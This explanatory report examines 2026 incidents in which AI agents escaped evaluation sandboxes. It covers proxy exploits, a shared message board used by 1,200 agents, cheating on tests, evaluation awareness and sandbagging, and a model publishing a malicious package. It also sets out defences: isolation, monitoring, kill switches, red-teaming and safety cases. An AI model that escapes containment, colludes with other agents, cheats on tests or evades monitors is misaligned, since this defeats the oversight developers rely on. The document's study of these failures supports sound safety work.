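One way to decide whether "escape" is the right word for an incident is to ask whether an ordinary program could have caused it by mistake. It is the wrong word for how Claude got out in Anthropic's case, because a simple network scanner that looked up the fictional company's name would also have contacted the real one. "Escape" suits the OpenAI case much better, since no ordinary program would have found unknown flaws in OpenAI's proxy, rebuilt a message board that staff had wiped, and recruited hundreds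 of others.

Faulty construction explains why the escape was possible and why agents tried so hard, but not what they did afterwards. Impossible tasks are also common outside laboratories, because files go missing and services break, and a safe agent would report the problem and stop. The impossible tasks didn't force agents to take part, since some with access to the same message board declined. Fixing the tasks would make such incidents rarer, but an evaluator who relied on that would be assuming that no future task will be broken by accident, as OpenAI's spreadsheet was.

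### What the companies' own accounts leave out

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies responsible for them. Reporting such incidents was still voluntary in the United States in the summer of 2026, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained to The Indian Express. A developer with no reported incidents may be safer than Anthropic, or it may not have reviewed its records for incidents to disclose.

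First accounts can also mislead readers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that OpenAI's initial post led her to assume that a few agents had broken out separately or that one agent had started several others. She then learned that 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had been working in large teams. Since an expert misjudged the case that badly, outsiders should be careful with the shorter disclosures from Google and Meta.

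The accounts give even less information about how often containment worked. OpenAI mentions that its agents tried many other attacks without success, but gives no number. Its technical report describes a few of these failures. The package proxy refused the agent on 8 May and three more requests on 6 July, and the network controls stopped a direct connection on 9 July. Agents also replaced a trusted test image in the proxy's store with one of their own, but OpenAI found no sign that any other workload ran it. OpenAI chose which attempts to describe, so these examples can't be used to estimate how many the restrictions stopped.

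Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate. If 1,000 tests end without an alarm, that is evidence of a strong sandbox only if agents attacked it and it stopped every attack. The agents may never have attacked it, or an attack may have gone unnoticed, as happened for months at Anthropic.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. If the logs also recorded every attempt that a restriction blocked, researchers could begin to compare how often each kind of restriction works.

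## What isolation costs the test

Closing the open paths would have prevented most of the 2026 incidents, but tighter restrictions change what a test measures. The agent loses tools it would have in real use and may notice that its environment is artificial. Some tasks become impossible, and security staff may no longer be able to see what the agent is doing. Speed seems to be a smaller concern, since Airlock had little effect on total task time.

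### Abilities that a closed test misses

A closed network rules out tasks that need the live internet. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, would lose about a fifth of its tasks, and a set of web-research tasks would lose far more. The OSWorld figure comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast such agents work, which needed tasks that would not change between runs. Three reviewers independently checked whether each of OSWorld's 369 tasks required a live public service, and kept the 295 that all three accepted. Tasks that only needed fixed files during set-up could stay, because staff can download those beforehand. The reviewers wanted repeatable results, but an evaluator could sort tasks the same way to find out which ones can run offline.

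Running tasks that need internet access offline would be worse than dropping them, because the failures would look like a lack of ability. This may have happened in a joint exercise by government institutes from several countries, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Two openly released models were given ten attempts at each of 79 capture-the-flag tasks. An AI system that scanned the transcripts for problems found failed attempts to use the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks with a success rate below 50%, and in very few of the easier ones.

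The missing connection didn't necessarily make those tasks hard, since an agent that is stuck may try the internet as a last resort. But the researchers checked by hand one task that both models had failed on every attempt. The transcript showed an agent unable to look up the address of a site that held a file, though the researchers could open the same file in an ordinary browser. Across all the tasks, a keyword search found signs of faults in the environment, such as a missing file or a timeout, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues think that more capable models would probably have found a way around the faults, but that the faults may have lowered the measured success rates.

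Restrictions can also make a task take more work without making models fail much more often. When the researchers removed the harness's tool for running Python but left Python installed, both models found simple workarounds and succeeded only slightly less often. But one model used 13 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and the other used 120 times as many. With a tighter limit on tokens or time, the models would probably have failed more often.

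Closing a sandbox early has a similar effect on long tasks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two hours per task in its main experiments and six hours in a further one. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the two-hour mark, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. The two-hour limit therefore understated the stronger model's ability, though it gave a fair result for the weaker one. The FutureSim results suggest that deleting an agent's notes might also hide ability.

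Open access can distort results in the other direction. The US standards agency NIST notes that code execution and internet access give models many unintended ways to complete a task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI detected attempted cheating in its cyber tests at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. Searching the web for solutions was a common method. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of its published scores. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that this review slows AISI's work and that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

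Cheating sometimes changes a score only slightly. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Taking BrowseComp offline to prevent this would have made the test useless. A hacking test that supplies its own tools, like AISI's Zero Energy, loses much less from being run offline.

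### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also take risks because it thinks nothing around it is real. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to break rules covertly. After training, the models covertly broke rules much less often, but they recognised tests more often. The researchers found evidence that recognising a test improved the models' behaviour, so the training may have achieved less than the results suggested.

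Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve newer models can make the distinction. Each model read transcripts and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test or from real use. Its score for a transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

Here K is the number of questions, and each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". The set had 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers summarised each model's scores as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's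 newest scored highest.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as upper bounds, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody checked. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. GPT-5.4 almost never identified tasks from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but it usually did when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. The benchmark doesn't measure how often models think about being tested or what they do about it. It also doesn't compare open sandboxes with closed ones, so the effect of isolation remains unmeasured.

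There is better evidence that sandboxes contain clues. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that an agent called OpenClaw identified the institute, partly from names left in network settings and certificates, and worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways. AISI had told it to find out as much as it could, so an agent with an ordinary task might never look for them. The institute doubts that removing more detail would solve the problem, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test.

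*Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares this with malware analysis, where defenders learned to worry about what their sandboxes reveal to the program under study. It advises evaluators to run the same tasks in environments with different tools, logging and delays, and to look for changes in behaviour. Evaluators could measure the effect of isolation the same way, by running harmless tasks with and without an internet connection.

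The known effects of evaluation awareness on behaviour are mixed. Anthropic found signs of it in Claude Opus 4.8 that appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects". But in one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package after wrongly deciding that it was in a simulation. The prompt made this mistake easier by falsely stating that the model had no internet access. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse in real use than it did in the test.

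### Impossible tasks and the search for a way out

About 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were from the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI calls these difficult tasks a significant factor in the agents' probing.

The figures show only an association, though, because OpenAI didn't compare solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task. Agents with difficult tasks may have worked longer and so had more time to explore, and agents that had finished had little reason to ask for help. Messages on the board also drew in other agents, and training had already rewarded some probing. Each of these could account for part of the 93%.

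The transcripts give some support for a causal link. Wang and colleagues describe agents that decided their assigned flaw could not be exploited and then searched the target for others. But Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early once they judged a flaw unexploitable. An evaluator could test the link by giving one model working and broken versions of the same tasks in a sealed sandbox and counting how often it probes in each.

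A task that no model has solved may also still be possible. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiments solved 239 ExploitGym tasks between them, and models at OpenAI have since found correct answers to 700. OpenAI's scorer was less strict because it didn't check how an agent got its answer, but many of the tasks the earlier models failed were probably just hard. The earlier estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible could still be right even though models have answered 78% of the tasks, because some of those answers may have been found without using the intended flaw. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret string in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them.

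Any impossible tasks in ExploitGym probably result from how its makers built the benchmark. They took flaws from real software, including many found by automatic testing tools, and don't have a working attack for each one. Opening the network would not make an unexploitable flaw exploitable. By contrast, in the spreadsheet and protein tasks that led agents to misuse OpenAI's proxy in May, the sandbox blocked files the agents needed. Mistakes in the instructions can also cause failures. One prompt in the joint exercise gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

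Internet access can make a broken task more dangerous. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A closed network would have kept the model from reaching the outside service.

Fixing or removing impossible tasks is better than opening the network. Before a run, staff can check that the sandbox contains every necessary file. If nobody knows whether a task has a solution, the harness can let the agent report that it is stuck. Agents in the joint exercise could do this, and one model gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts, compared with under 10% for the other.

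A model may give up too soon. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's maximum ability therefore has a reason to reward persistence. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, but they also probed the sandbox more.

### Activity hidden from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Security teams considering Claude Cowork asked why their software couldn't monitor what happened inside it. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine confining Claude also blocked the security software. That software could detect the virtual machine only as a single opaque program.

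Administrators can now retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Administrators may learn from a log how data was stolen, but only after the theft. Anthropic also moved some of the programs that connect Claude to other software out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. Anthropic gives no figure for how much activity customers' security software missed.

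Evaluators can usually see every tool call because the harness records them outside the sandbox. They can still miss what a command does while it runs, such as starting other programs. Sensors inside the virtual machine can record this, but an agent that takes over the guest kernel could disable them. Sensors outside the virtual machine are safer but provide less detail. OpenAI's alerts in June and July came from network and account activity outside the sandboxes, and staff then had to work out what the agents were doing.

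Asking the model afterwards doesn't supply the missing information. When AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

### What isolation saves

Isolation has these drawbacks, but it reduces how much people have to supervise. Within weeks of Claude Code's launch, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue: users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less and less attention to them. Few people can stay alert for long when they refuse only about one request in 14. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most requests may have been harmless.

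Claude Code's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or whether people consider the remaining requests more carefully. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work, which helps only if they notice when it goes wrong.

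A closed sandbox is more useful in large tests, because it can block actions without human review, and nobody can approve every command from tens of thousands of agents. An automatic reply is a poor replacement for human approval, because an agent may treat it as permission, as GPT-6 Astra often did. For dangerous-capability tests, a closed sandbox is usually worth using even if some tasks have to be dropped, as long as the evaluator reports which ones and doesn't count them as failures.

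## How a developer can check that a sandbox holds

A closed sandbox is worth the effort only if it is actually closed. Some checks are as simple as trying to connect to the outside from within it, while others need a capable attacker or a plan for how staff will respond to an alarm.

### Before the test starts

The developer begins by listing every service that code in the sandbox can contact. Besides any package proxy, these may include the DNS resolver, the scoring software, the log collector and the cloud provider's management systems. For each service, the developer notes what it can contact, which credentials it holds, and whether agents in different sandboxes can write to it. Checking for shared write access would have revealed the risk that agents could use OpenAI's proxy as a message board before any agent discovered this. In its technical report, OpenAI names cloud infrastructure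 and private network links as other possible indirect routes out of a sandbox. The developer can also use the list to decide what to delete, such as the legacy function whose flaw let agents become administrators of the proxy in June.

Next, the developer tests that forbidden connections fail. A script inside the sandbox tries to contact an outside address, look up an outside domain name and reach a neighbouring sandbox. It should also try a connection that the rules allow, because if that fails too, the script may be broken. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. One test is not enough because, as OpenAI points out, gaps can open through human error or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. OpenAI is adding automated probes to repeat these tests. This check finds paths that someone left open, but it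 would have missed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's proxy.

Someone has to attack the environment before the real test to find unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. Its September guidelines, as The Indian Express reports, recommend using versions of the model saved during the current training run as attackers, and attacking every service the model could touch. An older model might miss a flaw that the new one would find.

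A developer can test a sandbox by having a capable model try to break out of it. This puts a dangerous model in a sandbox that nobody has fully tested, so the test should run on a copy with no internet connection and no real credentials. A failed attack doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure, because the model may lack skill or may not report what it found. To check for this, the developer can plant a few known flaws beforehand and count how many the model reports.

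Outside attackers can find problems that a developer would dismiss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI at first thought the product's defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. ChatGPT Agent is a product, not a test sandbox, but a developer who reviews sandbox flaws one at a time could also wrongly dismiss them.

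### Logs and transcripts

The harness should write its log where the agent cannot alter it, as Abdollahi and colleagues arrange in Airlock. OpenAI suggests write-once storage in its guidelines, which allows new entries but not changes to old ones. The developer can test this protection by trying to delete an entry from inside the sandbox. The developer can also compare the transcript with the firewall's record. A connection that appears only in the firewall's record means something ran without the harness recording it.

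Someone then has to read the transcripts, and a search can miss important ones. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search for relevant runs in its July review, and the review missed a set that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, about three months before the earliest incident Anthropic had reported.

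Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how well the method detects incidents unlike those four, and a Claude model was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models.

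OpenAI reviews its models' activity during runs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes detectors that look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, a second model that reads its recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened. To catch the detectors' mistakes, OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. Activity from its most advanced training runs goes straight to the second model. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

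### Deciding which alert stops a run

Developers should decide in advance which alerts end a run, as OpenAI has now done with its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. The company is also working on a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Anthropic intervenes earlier, before the tool call runs. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* quotes the company's description of a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This will presumably end some harmless runs, but repeating a test does much less harm than an intrusion.

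In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central shutdown system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this blocking on failure at first covered only research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

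CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research job's own process may keep running after the operator cuts off the model. A program that the agent had already started in its sandbox might also keep running, so the operator should shut down the sandbox and its network connections too.

The 35 seconds are also a small part of the possible delay. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in its monitoring system, and responders may then take another 30 minutes to decide. But in the September DNS incident, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A developer can measure its own delay by staging a harmless violation without warning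 the staff on duty.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent attacks a sandbox in 1,000 independent runs and never escapes. If the true chance of an escape in one run is p, the chance of 1,000 runs without one is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

A test of 1,000 runs with no escapes cannot rule out an escape rate of about 0.3%, or three in every 1,000 runs. As a rule of thumb, when no run ends in an escape, the upper limit on the escape rate is 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without an escape. The limit applies only to the sandbox and the kind of attacker in the test.

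Even a rate of one in a million can be too high for a large developer. The chance of at least one failure in 100,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. In a million runs it rises to about 63%.

Developers add layers of protection to get lower rates than they could ever measure directly. If three layers each fail in 1% of runs, and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

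0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million runs. But suppose that in 0.1% of runs a single cause disables all three, such as a stolen administrator credential that controls every layer. The combined rate is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001

This is about 1,000 times higher, almost entirely because of the shared cause. Making each layer ten times more reliable would barely change the total. The developer would do better to give the layers different software and separate administrators. OpenAI now puts independent network controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster, and is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

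### When agents share discoveries

These calculations can greatly underestimate the risk when agents communicate. Suppose the same three layers have no shared cause of failure, and each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of breaking any one layer. If the agents work alone, one of them has to break all three layers in the same run, and the chance that any of them does is about 0.1%.

Now suppose the agents run one after another and each leaves its discoveries for the next. Each agent can then work on the first layer that is still unbroken, without repeating earlier break-ins. The group gets out if any three of the 1,000 agents break a layer, and the chance of that is about 99.7%, even though the layers are as strong as before. This assumes that a discovery keeps working for later agents, as it often did on OpenAI's message board.

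A clean test record is also weaker evidence when agents can share information. If 1,000 agents can exchange notes, the developer has run one trial of a group, not 1,000 independent trials. After one clean trial, the 95% upper limit on the group's escape rate is 95%, so the developer has learned almost nothing about that rate. To count the runs separately, the developer has to make sure that the agents cannot communicate and that nothing from one run carries over to the next. This is a good reason for OpenAI to include forbidden communication among its attackers' goals.

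### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

On 20 July 2026, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began requiring every job in its research container service to run in a microVM. It initially denied these jobs all outbound network access. It also blocked their access to the package proxy and later removed the proxy from the service. Removing the proxy probably did more than the microVMs to prevent a repeat, because agents had reached the internet through it on 8 July, before any of them broke out of a sandbox.

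OpenAI's longer plan includes tripwires and more sensors on its machines. Tripwires are decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. A decoy credential, for example, has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and announced its changes on 31 August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an operational security failure and to two problems in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company's July account put less of the blame on the models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models try to escape from its virtual machines. Anthropic also blocked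 outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters and reassigned about 150 product engineers, mainly to security.

Anthropic will also require outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access and to monitor runs continuously. The testers must have the model look for flaws in the environment under close human supervision before the test, and confirm whether the tasks are possible. These rules address the causes of Anthropic's incidents well, since all the incidents took place in environments that a partner had built.

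Outsiders seem to have checked the companies' explanations more than their fixes. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and help identify improvements, but does not claim that CrowdStrike tested the new sandboxes. The METR and Redwood review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or responded to a false alert.

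METR's planned review at Anthropic was to include all the transcripts and the ability to run the models involved. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by October METR's researchers had the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews. These terms are clearly better than those of the OpenAI review, but access alone does not show that the new sandboxes work.

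### Safety cases

A safety case would combine the results of these checks into one argument. A dangerous-capability test needs this argument while the model is still in development. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

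For a hacking test, the main claim might be that the agent cannot affect any computer outside the practice network. The developer would support it with the list of services, the connection tests, the results of the attacks and the measured time to stop a run. The hardest part to defend is that the list is complete, because testing can show that a listed path is closed but not that every path was listed. Lampson's conditions have the same problem.

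OpenAI's September guidelines treated safety cases as a goal, but about six weeks later the company required an approved one for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Cases introduced so quickly are probably much less rigorous than those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The requirement is still useful if it makes researchers write down why a job's sandbox should hold before the job starts.

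### Rules and guidance

AISI's protocol, with its three separate isolation settings, is the most specific official guidance on test sandboxes discussed here. AISI has helped CAISI and others adopt its sandboxing tools, but developers don't have to use the tools or follow the protocol.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework is a company policy, and OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee.

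OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet its obligations under two binding laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. That wording might cover an agent that escapes during internal use, but it is less clear whether it covers a model still in training.
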